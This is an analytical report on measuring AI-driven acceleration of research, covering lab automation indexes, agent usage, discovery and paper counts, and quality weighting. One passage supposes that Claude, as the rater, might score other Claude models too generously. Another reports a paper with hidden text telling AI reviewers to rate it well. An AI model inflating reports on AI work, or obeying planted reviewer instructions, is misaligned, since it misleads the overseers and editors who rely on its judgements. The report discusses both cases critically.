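Much of the gain disappears before release. Some of the extra code may be discarded drafts, and people still have to test and combine the rest. Downloads depend on users' needs, which do not grow just because programmers work faster. If total downloads stayed the same while releases rose by 30%, the average release would have 23% fewer downloads. But downloads are an imperfect measure of value, since a better version of a program can help existing users without attracting new ones.

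An AI laboratory is its own customer. Code that makes a training run more reliable is useful even if nobody outside the laboratory downloads it, so the gain may shrink less than it would at a software company. But the code still has to pass review, which has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company now has Claude check every proposed change first. In a test on old code, these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website. The test covered only bugs that had already caused incidents, and Anthropic does not give the number of false alarms, which would take up engineers' time.

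Code quality could decline as the quantity of code grows. Many Anthropic staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. If they are right, a quality-adjusted count would have risen more slowly than a count of lines in 2025, as Claude's share of the code grew, and faster than a count of lines in 2026, as its code caught up with people's.

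### A scale for how much AI does

Writing code is only one part of research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than 60 tasks at an AI company, so that researchers can track automation across the whole job. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation, but its descriptions are too broad for tracking automation within AI research. For example, one task it lists for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers nearly everything they do.

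Epoch AI groups its tasks into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running experiments and systems, analysing results, and communicating them. It rates each task from 0 to 5. Anthropic calls these ratings automation levels (AL).

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up | Work much as before |
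| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Direct most of the work and review everything |
| AL3 | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and join the parts together |
| AL4 | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5 | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

The scale describes who does the work, so a task can reach AL5 without being done faster. Epoch AI also warns that its ratings are quite subjective and that its list of tasks will need to change. Some may disappear, since AI systems might not need to write memos to each other, and new ones will appear.

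Splitting tasks more finely can also change the result. Suppose AI leads two out of ten tasks, or 20%. If someone divides one of those two into five smaller tasks, AI leads six out of 14, or 43%, although the work hasn't changed. Epoch AI split a task whenever it thought AI would probably automate its parts at very different times. It also made finer splits in work that requires research judgement, because experts disagree about how soon AI will be able to do it. These rules make sense for finding out what AI can do, but a simple count of the resulting tasks has no fixed relation to hours or value. A price index has the same problem when it gives every product equal weight.

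### The Anthropic R&D Automation Index

Anthropic applied the scale to its own work in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the resulting index, which covers AI research and development, as one of three measurements, alongside its oversight of AI agents and its division of computation. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic compiled the index from internal work records, including messages on Slack, its office chat system. Claude then rated the work.

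The share of work at AL4, where Claude leads, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Raj adds in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and that no measured area had reached AL5. At least 64% of the work was therefore at AL3, where people still direct the AI closely.

The size of the increase partly reflects the choice of threshold. Suppose that in August 26% of the work was at AL4, 64% at AL3 and 10% at AL2, and that February differed only in having 1% at AL4 and 89% at AL3. The share at AL4 would have risen from 1% to 26%, but the average level only from 2.91 to 3.16. The average is not a better measure, because the steps between levels may not be equal. But the share above a threshold leaves out improvements that do not cross it and fully counts work that only just does.

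Work records may also give a distorted sample. A bug that ten people discuss on Slack leaves more evidence than a decision two managers make over lunch, and the decision may matter more. The index could miss some of the work that people still do by themselves.

As the rater, Claude might rate other Claude models' contributions too generously, or take an agent's confident message as proof that the agent led the work. A constant bias would affect the level of the index more than its trend. But if Anthropic changed the rater or its instructions between months, some of the trend could come from that change. Having one model rate every month's records with the same instructions would prevent this. People would also need to rate a random sample without seeing Claude's answers to measure the constant bias.

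Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators inside the company monitor such measurements. They could check the ratings against the original records, which outsiders cannot see.

### More automation at almost the same pace

Even a perfectly accurate index could rise sharply while research hardly sped up. Suppose a research team repeats a cycle of 100 tasks that takes 20 working days. It spends ten days waiting for experiments to finish, six choosing ideas and interpreting results, and four writing and fixing code, which accounts for 26 of the tasks. In February, people do the coding in close collaboration with AI, so it is at AL3.

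By August, AI leads all 26 coding tasks and finishes them in three days. The share of tasks at AL4 has risen from zero to 26%, but the cycle still takes 19 days, so the team is only 5% faster. If people need an extra day to review the code, the cycle takes 20 days again and the team is no faster than before.

| Change since February | Share at AL4 | Length of cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 days | none |
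| AI leads the coding | 26% | 19 days | 5% |
| AI leads the coding, with an extra day of review | 26% | 20 days | none |
| Experiments run twice as fast, without more automation | 0% | 15 days | 33% |

In the last row, by contrast, faster chips speed up the team by a third while the automation index stays at zero. The first three rows follow from Amdahl's law, but the index also fails to measure how much faster the automated tasks have become.

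Automation could still be valuable in the second row if the coders used the time they saved for other work, such as a second project. The team would then make more progress than you would expect from the 5% shorter cycle. It would need enough chips for another set of experiments, and enough good ideas to justify them. Anthropic says its employees now have far more new ideas and tools than the company has the capacity to pursue, so ideas may not be the limit there.

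### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI tracks how long its agents run. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked.

A workday here means eight hours, so 3.1 agent-workdays are nearly 25 hours, equivalent to one agent running around the clock for each person at work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands over to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. It counts the time agents spend running, so a job that takes an agent eight hours counts as a full workday even if a person could do it in one hour, and a week's work that an agent does in ten minutes counts as 2% of a workday. If OpenAI's agents became twice as fast and did the same tasks,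 the figure would halve.

Spending has similar problems as a measure. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. At the $150 an hour that METR assumes for skilled labour, those sums would pay for half a day and nearly six days of a person's time. But OpenAI values the inference at the prices it charges customers, which may be well above its own costs. If those prices changed, the figures would change too, even if researchers used their agents in the same way.

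OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. Use of its coding agent grew as well, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also increased significantly. A researcher with twice as many chips could run twice as many experiments without any help from AI. Dividing the number of experiments by the available computing power would not fully correct for this, since agents may make it easier to run many small experiments instead of a few large ones.

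OpenAI also sorted the tokens that its coding agents produced into Epoch AI's categories. Between January and August, use rose in every category, with notable increases in technical help and experiment monitoring. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the tokens. Tokens are a poor measure of importance, though, because a decision that commits a month of computation might take only a few sentences. The small fraction does suggest that people still did most of the planning, as OpenAI says.

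Some of OpenAI's evidence is less direct but easier to interpret. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and one team stopped holding help sessions because so few people came. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. This suggests agents removed a delay, although more reliable equipment could also have reduced the need for help.

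Total activity can stay nearly the same while the work changes a great deal. In August, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run Astra, its most capable model. The following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of that class fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so the total changed little.

### How much direction the agents still need

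OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention might be a short reply or a complete change of approach, so this share does not measure how much human time the tasks took.

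At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Claude again judged the sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. People choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may have learned what it does well, which would raise the success rate even if the model stayed the same. They may also have given better models harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

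Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, then asked different Claude models what they would have done instead. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated the suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview.

In these cases, the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the researcher chose badly in one decision out of ten, a model with a success rate of 64% on those decisions and 20% on the rest would improve on the researcher's choice about 24% of the time. It might be useful as an adviser, but only if the researcher could tell which suggestions to follow.

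This limit on judgement is one reason AI can lead a large share of the work without greatly speeding up research. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Earlier in the year, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. METR's later estimate of a doubling at Anthropic challenges that view for one company, but it relies on the capability trend rather than on any of these counts of work.

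### Metrics that could fill the gap

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for automation and its effects on progress and on people's ability to oversee research. Several would help connect the work AI does with what the laboratory achieves.

| Metric | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that compare people, AI, and people working with AI | Whether AI improves results on the same tasks | Results depend on the tasks and on people's skill |
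| Automatic records of how researchers spend their time | Where the time that AI saves goes | Privacy |
| Share of AI-produced work with defects, by level of review | Whether extra output brings extra errors | The company must label and follow each piece of work |
| Division of computation between activities | Whether agents compete with experiments for chips | The company must classify how it uses its chips |
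| Computation as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Prices affect the share |

The last metric, computation's share of spending, is fairly easy to calculate but also easy to misread. If a laboratory spends $60 million on computation and $40 million on staff, the share is 60%. If chip prices then rise by half and the laboratory buys the same quantity, the share rises to 69% without any further automation. Todd thought the price of computation might already be rising.

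The number of researchers is also an ambiguous measure. Chan and colleagues suggest that a fall could be a sign of automation. But if AI makes each researcher more productive, a company with plenty of money and chips might hire more.

Records of how researchers spend their time would be the most useful addition to the Automation Index. In the 20-day cycle example, they would show whether people spent the day they saved reviewing code, starting another project or waiting for chips. Defect rates would show whether the review was necessary. Chan and colleagues also recommend tracking from year to year how much computation is needed to reach a fixed score, which would test whether the extra work had produced better methods.

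Companies could begin with staff surveys, headcounts and spending shares, which Chan and colleagues consider relatively straightforward. Time records need new software, and tracking defects takes the most effort. Some of the results would be commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. These totals would protect trade secrets but could hide an acceleration at a single company.

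## Counting research results and weighting them by quality

Code, experiments and hours of agent time are only steps towards a result. Researchers outside the laboratories can count results, such as security flaws found, open problems solved and papers posted, using public records that often go back decades. But in a plain count, a trivial result counts as much as a major one, so economists have devised several ways of weighting results by quality.

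### Discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms

The broadest count so far comes from METR. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, Cunningham and Rush (2026) collected all the public data series they could find and looked for a change of slope around January 2026. They count any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, whether people or AI made it. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain despite their checks.

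The clearest change is in security vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. The fourth column assumes that disclosures continue at the same pace for the rest of 2026.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed so far in 2026 | Yearly rate relative to 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18, possibly 27 |
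| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

Credits to AI account for most of the increase at cURL and OpenSSL but little of it at Firefox and Microsoft. A high or low share of credits is poor evidence of how much AI contributed, because finders may not mention that they used AI, and 14 of the 15 credits at cURL show only that the finder worked for an AI security company.

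Serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones. At cURL, however, the more serious flaws increased proportionally more, from 2 to 14, while minor ones rose from 7 to 22. Only three of those 14 have an AI credit, and the numbers are small.

Lists of flaws that attackers have exploited provide a rough quality weight. The security company VulnCheck found that its list of exploited flaws grew 10% faster in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while disclosures of all flaws rose by 45%. However, attackers may take months or years to exploit a flaw. This weight also omits the best outcome, which is finding a dangerous flaw and fixing it before anyone can exploit it.

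In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush found a likely but weaker acceleration. Monthly combinatorics submissions to arXiv, a public server for papers not yet peer reviewed, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. More papers need not mean more discoveries, so they also examined lists of open problems. The most famous lists are too short to show a trend. Mathematicians had settled only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by August, and the last dated solution from David Hilbert's 1900 list came in 1998. A list of 78 problems in computational geometry showed no acceleration. In 2026, an AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture settled one of the 18 problems on Stephen Smale's list.

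Ben Green's list of 100 problems has a steadier history, with 13 solutions from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. In the next eight months, people and AI systems solved two more problems and half of another. Even if the half counts as a full solution, the old rate would give a more than 10% chance of three or more solutions in eight months.

Paul Erdős left many more problems, but their solutions are hard to date. Cunningham and Rush used the year of the paper cited for each solution. However, Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of problems, warns against using his records to measure speed. The resulting series rises in 2024, for unknown reasons, and again in 2026 as the number of AI solutions grows.

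Even the word "open" can mislead. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, calls a problem open if he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in papers he had missed, which was useful but added no new discoveries.

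Algorithms showed no clear acceleration in any of seven series:

| Series | What it measures | Recent record |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model | Five AI contributions; regular progress since September 2025 |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip | AI cut the 2.59-second record by about 23% |
| Hutter Prize | Size of a compressed file of Wikipedia text | No improvement since October 2023 |
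| Gurobi | Speed of commercial optimisation software | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in the 2022–2025 releases |
| MIPLIB | Best known answers to a public set of optimisation problems | Largest waves of improvements in late 2019 and early 2020; later years active but not faster |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 |
| Matrix multiplication | Best proven limit on how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices | Exponent fell from 2.3737 to 2.3713 between 2010 and 2024 |

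Some of these series could hardly have shown a change in early 2026. Gurobi releases one version a year and had not yet published its 2026 result, and improvements to the matrix exponent come years apart. Still, Cunningham and Rush find the lack of acceleration puzzling, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported in a January paper that they had beaten the best known result on all five optimisation problems they attempted, at very little cost.

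One possible explanation is that laboratories keep their better algorithms secret. Anthropic has also limited how much its public Fable 5 model helps with developing leading language models. Another possible explanation is higher spending on the search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million of model use for finding and fixing them, and extra spending can increase the number of discoveries without making each search more productive. AI may also be better at finding flaws than at improving algorithms that experts have refined for years.

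All these series cover results that are fairly easy to check. Most of physics, chemistry and biology has no comparable score, so the series are a poor guide to science as a whole.

### Counting papers

Papers cover far more of science than lists of problems do. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, James Brand (2026) analysed the records of nearly all arXiv papers from the past 20 years and the full text of about 70,000. The number of papers in the main AI category more than quadrupled in recent years, but other categories grew only slightly faster than before. More than 40% of the computer science papers he sampled mentioned language models or something similar. He suspects that language models have so far mainly led to more research about language models. Several of his data series end in 2025, so they do not contradict the later doubling in combinatorics.

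Measured output per author depends on how credit is divided among co-authors. Suppose two researchers each write two papers alone one year, then write four together the next. If each gets full credit for every paper, papers per author double, although the pair has produced no more than before. Among people who had published before 2020, Brand found that output rose sharply when he gave each author full credit for every paper, but was nearly flat when he divided the credit between co-authors.

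Brand also checked whether individual papers contained more results. The number of theorems and similar formal results did not change noticeably, in total or per 10,000 words. To assess quality, he had AI agents review 4,800 proofs. The error rate seemed to rise in 2025, although errors that AI can detect should have become rarer if authors were using AI to check their work before posting it. The agents were not perfect reviewers, but the result suggests that many mathematicians were not yet using AI to check their proofs.

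*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study in *Science*, found a larger effect on the people who use AI. The researchers examined 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They trained a detector to recognise AI-assisted abstracts, dated each author's adoption of AI from their first flagged paper, and compared adopters with similar authors who had no flagged papers. After adoption, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (mostly social science and law).

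These gains are compatible with Brand's nearly flat totals. If a fifth of authors wrote 40% more and the rest wrote as much as before, total output would rise by only 8%. The gains may exaggerate AI's effect, because the study cannot establish cause. An author having a productive few months posts more papers, which gives the detector more chances to flag one, so the productive spell may look like a result of adopting AI. The gains could also understate the effect, because the detector misses authors who heavily edit AI text and the data predate reasoning models.

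Kusumegi and colleagues used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a measure of quality. Papers with longer sentences and words were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference followed the same pattern. Readers can therefore no longer treat polished, complex prose as a sign of good research, though this does not show that the average paper got worse.

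### Three answers from the same papers

Suppose a field produced 100 papers last year, one worth 100 units and 99 worth 1 unit each. This year it produces 300, one worth 100 units and 299 worth 1 unit each.

| Measure | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 100 | 300 | 3 times |
| Summed value | 199 | 399 | 2 times |
| Value of the best paper | 100 | 100 | none |

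Meanwhile, the average value of a paper falls by a third, from 1.99 units to 1.33. All these figures are correct, but which one matters depends on the purpose. The number of papers reflects how much work reviewers face, whereas a laboratory that needs only one good training method cares mainly about the best result.

How much the summed value grows depends on how much the best paper is worth. If that paper were worth 1,000 units in each year, the total would rise by only 18%, but if it were worth 10, the total would rise 2.8-fold. Any choice of weights therefore affects the measured growth, and a quality-weighted count needs good estimates of the value of the few most important results.

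### Citations and share prices

The most familiar weight is the number of times later work cites a paper or patent. In *A Penny for Your Quotes* (1990), Manuel Trajtenberg tested this on patents for CT scanners, counting each patent as one plus the number of citations it received. The weighted count followed his estimates of the scanners' benefit to users much more closely than a plain count did.

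Citations take years to accumulate, so a fair comparison between years has to count each paper's citations over the same period after publication. An analyst who counts two years of citations cannot weight papers from late 2026 until late 2028.

Citation counts also inflate as a field grows. In the example above, if every paper cites 30 others, the field produces 3,000 citations in the first year and 9,000 in the second. Older papers then seem to become more important simply because more papers are being written. Analysts often correct for this by dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. But that makes the average weight exactly 1 every year, so the field's weighted total equals its plain paper count, which triples in the example even though the true value only doubles. This correction can help rank papers within a year, but it cannot show whether a whole field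 has sped up.

AI may also change citations directly. Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters cited somewhat newer work and were 12% more likely to cite books, so a paper's citation count can change even if its quality does not. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, an audit found that one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Such references are still too rare to distort many citation totals, but they suggest that some authors have not read what they cite.

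Share prices provide a faster weight. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (2017), Leonid Kogan and colleagues estimated a patent's value from the change in its owner's share price over the three days starting with the day the patent was granted. Most movements in share prices have nothing to do with patents, so they used a statistical model to estimate the part that did. They also allowed for investors having already expected the patent:

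patent's value = company's value × return due to the patents / ((1 − *p*) × *N*),

where *p* is the chance of approval that investors had assumed and *N* is the number of patents the company received that day. Suppose a company worth $10 billion receives two patents, and the model attributes a 0.1% rise in its shares to them. The rise is worth $10 million. If investors had already put the chance of approval at 56%, the $10 million reflects only the remaining 44% of the value, so the two patents are worth about $23 million, or $11 million each.

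The equal split misvalues both patents when one is valuable and the other is worthless. The method also measures the benefit to shareholders, so a patent that only blocks competitors can seem as valuable as one that helps the public. It leaves out unlisted companies and unpatented discoveries, including most mathematics and any training method that a laboratory keeps secret.

### Wording and expert opinion

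Patents can be weighted by their text when there are no citations or share prices. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), Bryan Kelly and colleagues treated a patent as important if its wording differed from that of earlier patents but resembled that of later ones. They divided its similarity to later patents by its similarity to earlier ones, so a patent with similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 scores 3, while one with 0.3 for both scores 1.

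This method can give a paper a high score because its subject became popular, even if its ideas weren't important. Brand converted 380,000 titles and abstracts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compared each abstract with the 25 most similar ones from the month before. Papers on language processing became more alike as soon as ChatGPT appeared. Brand thinks this was because the field had turned to studying language models, not because researchers were using them to write. If he is right, an unremarkable early paper on chatbots would score highly just because thousands of later papers covered the same subject.

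Experts can recognise an important result in unfamiliar or clumsy wording, but their time is limited and their judgements vary. AI reviewers could rate far more papers, but Brand, who tried using them to rate novelty, doubts that he can trust the results. Some authors also try to manipulate reviews. Retraction Watch describes a paper containing a hidden instruction for AI reviewers to give it a good review, written in tiny text that matched the colour of a graph.

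### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, which are a good test for these weights. The first difficulty is deciding what to count. OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families, and one family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) give figures for several narrower counts in *On mass-produced math*.

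| Unit | Number |
|---|---|
| Manuscripts | 722 |
| Families of related results | 372 |
| Problems that OpenAI claims to have solved completely | about 234 |
| Results with a complete proof in Lean | about 156 |
| Apparent solutions to problems on an AI-ranked "top 500" list | 90 |
| Results worthy of a Fields Medal, in Leech and colleagues' opinion | at least 3 |

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This check reliably shows whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem matters. Someone also has to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the one stated in the manuscript, and Leech and colleagues say that nobody had yet done this for the release.

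In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the solution's Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. A count of research results could therefore record this work as one discovery, two proofs, or one checked proof and one unchecked proof.

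A single error can also affect several papers in a large release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. The error would have had little effect on a text-based measure, since correcting a sign changes almost none of the wording.

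Citations would not have been a much better measure. One of the most striking manuscripts claims that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region that mathematicians had been unable to rule out. Four other papers in the release cite it. A simple count would credit the model for citing itself, even though these citations are not independent evidence that the result is useful. The claim has a Lean proof, which is much stronger evidence that it is correct.

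Experts disagreed, partly because they were judging different things. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, while Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era for mathematics. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found one paper so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. An unreadable proof can still be correct, however, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, though he thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

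A thorough expert assessment would also be slow. If a specialist spent two weeks on each of the 372 families, assessing the whole release would take about 16 working years.

The release is even less informative about the rate of discovery. The 372 families amount to about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model, but this is not the model's success rate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Some mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, which would make the total hard to compare with progress on a fixed list. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

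Failed attempts also add to the cost. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the average result used $100 to $1,000 of computation. There were about 11 attempts for every published family, so if each attempt cost as much as a success, each family would have cost $1,100 to $11,000, excluding the cost of checking the proofs. That would still be cheap for a solution to a long-standing problem. But a few results, including the one on the zeta function, did not follow the standard procedure and may have cost far more.

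### Two research questions given to AI agents

The other test is much smaller but has better-informed judges. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation for each question. The papers' original authors then graded the results, a method the study calls shadow evaluation.

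The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The count is therefore two if it includes every project with finished engineering, and zero if it includes only projects that substantially advanced their research question. Judging the projects by citations or the wording of later work would have taken years, and judging them by share prices would have been impossible.

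The original authors have already spent months finding out which approaches work, so they are less likely than an ordinary reviewer to be misled by polished writing. But they may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. The method also needs strong unpublished papers, since an agent might otherwise find or remember the answer. Two papers are enough to show that finished engineering can hide a lack of scientific progress, but they are far too few to estimate how often agents succeed or whether their success rate is rising.

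## Where quality adjustment fails for research output

Citations, share prices and expert opinion can give very different values for the same result. A quality-adjusted price index for research would replace these values with a single figure for how much research a laboratory's spending produced.

The case for a quality-adjusted index depends on five assumptions: the same product is sold in more than one period, its price reflects its worth, its worth is already apparent when statisticians measure it, the worth of many products together is the sum of their individual worths, and the characteristics that indicate quality this year will still indicate it next year. Research fails to meet each condition to some extent, although some of the failures have partial remedies.

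### Discoveries happen once

A matched-model index tracks the price of the same product over time, but repeating a research result is worth much less than producing it first. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million proving a theorem, and a year later another laboratory repeats the proof by the same route for $100,000. The index would show a 90% fall in the theorem's price. If research budgets stayed at $1 million, dividing them by the index would show ten times as much research, but that output would be ten copies of the same proof. The second copy might be useful as a check on the first, and the other eight would be worth nothing. Light did not have this problem, because people found uses for more of it as it became cheaper.

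Some research does produce the same kind of output repeatedly. Jones gives determining a protein's structure as an example of a narrow research outcome. Each structure is new, but the results all take the same form, so a laboratory can compare the cost of determining one this year with the cost last year. Fixed training targets also recur. Nobody needs another model as weak as GPT-2, but the falling cost of training one shows how much methods have improved.

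Robbins, Belay and colleagues (2012), in *Industry-level Output Price Indexes for R&D*, explain that regular measures of price and productivity need either a standard project or standard characteristics. Statisticians can already price the made-to-order work of architects and engineers, because a firm can say each year what it would charge for the same building. Researchers cannot quote a yearly price for the same discovery, because once it is made, anyone can look it up.

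However, a research question can recur for someone who doesn't know the answer. For example, AI agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors had already answered them. A laboratory could keep a set of its own results secret, put the same questions to each new model, and use the cost of answering them as a true matched price. But the answers might leak into training data. The questions would also cover only what people had already found out, so the index would miss any discovery that only the newer system could make. Economists have the same trouble with consumer products that have no predecessor, and a reservation price for an undiscovered theorem would be even harder to estimate.

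### Research rarely has a price

Companies do most of their research for their own use. *Measuring R&D in the National Economic Accounting System* (Crawford, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American national accounts. Businesses invested $214 billion in research and development (R&D) in 2009, excluding software research. Business units did $97 billion of this research for their own use, and headquarters and research units of the same company provided another $76 billion. No outside buyer ever agreed to a price for this research, which made up 81% of the total.

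Where prices exist, they can be a poor guide to value because research is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of a result leaves just as much for everyone else. Only one buyer at a time can use a computer, so its price only has to reflect that buyer's gain. The value of a training method is the total gain to everyone who uses it, which depends on whether the inventor publishes the method. A method that saves 1% of training costs is worth $10 million a year to a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on training, and $100 million a year if ten such laboratories use it.

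Robbins and colleagues point out that companies find it hard to sell research while still using it themselves, because they cannot easily control who else gets it. This tends to hold prices down. But an inventor who does control a unique product can charge far more than a competitive price. Two equally useful results may therefore sell for very different amounts.

Market valuations, such as the rise in a company's share price after it receives a patent, can still capture the part of the value that goes to the owner. This is enough for some purposes. Robbins and colleagues, for example, wanted only the price of research to the company that pays for it, so they left out benefits with no explicit price, such as the extra years of life from a new drug. The benefits to other companies need a separate estimate, which the BLS has produced for the American economy.

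A measure of private value, such as one based on share prices, tracks the speed of research well only if owners capture about the same fraction of the research's total value over time. Suppose one year's research is worth $100 million and its owners capture 40% of that. The next year's research is worth $200 million, but AI has made it easier for competitors to copy, so the owners capture only 20%. They gain $40 million in each year, so the measure would show no growth in research even though its value had doubled.

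### Value can take decades to appear

Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866. Hardly any biologists saw their importance until 1900, when other botanists reached similar results and found his paper. A quality-adjusted index would have given the work almost no weight in 1870 but treated the same experiments as the basis of a new science in 1910.

Late recognition makes recent research look worse than it is. Suppose every year's research is equally valuable, and people recognise another tenth of that value with each year that passes. People would then recognise half the value of five-year-old research but only a tenth of the value of one-year-old research, so the newer research would look 80% less valuable. Comparing research at the same age, as is done with citations, corrects for this only if recognition always takes equally long. If AI systems read every new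 paper and pick out the useful ones within weeks, recent research will look better than older research did at the same age, even if it is no better.

An index could use forecasts instead of waiting for outcomes. Experts might estimate the chance that each new training method will be in use at a leading laboratory three years later. If they give each of 300 methods a 10% chance, they expect 30 to succeed. If only 12 do, their forecasts were too high by a factor of 2.5, and next year's index can allow for that.

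The experts' ability to tell good methods from bad ones also matters. The Brier score measures this as the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower scores are better. A panel that gave every method a 10% chance of success would score 0.042. A panel that gave 50% to 20 methods, including all 12 successes, and 0% to the rest would score 0.017.

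A faster test would use past results whose importance is already known. An AI model trained only on pre-2015 text could forecast which 2015 papers would matter, and researchers could score its answers immediately. Researchers can't learn much from either test about a modern Mendel, because the most important forecasts take the longest to check. A correction based on human-invented methods may also be wrong for methods that AI invents.

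### Results do not add up

Suppose a new chip and a new program that translates code for it are useless without each other. Together they save a laboratory $100 million. Removing either one would lose the whole saving, so each appears to be worth $100 million, and adding the two gives $200 million. If the laboratory instead credits each with the saving it adds when it arrives, the full $100 million goes to whichever arrives second.

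When one result can replace another, adding their values can give a total that is too high or too low, depending on how the laboratory values each one. If two methods each cut training computation by 30% in the same way, using both still saves only 30%. Valuing each method on its own gives a total of 60%. Valuing each by what the laboratory would lose without it gives a total of zero, because the other method would take its place.

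The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids both errors by averaging over every order in which the results could have arrived. It gives the chip and the program $50 million each. But calculating it for 20 results requires knowing the value of more than a million combinations, most of which nobody will have tried.

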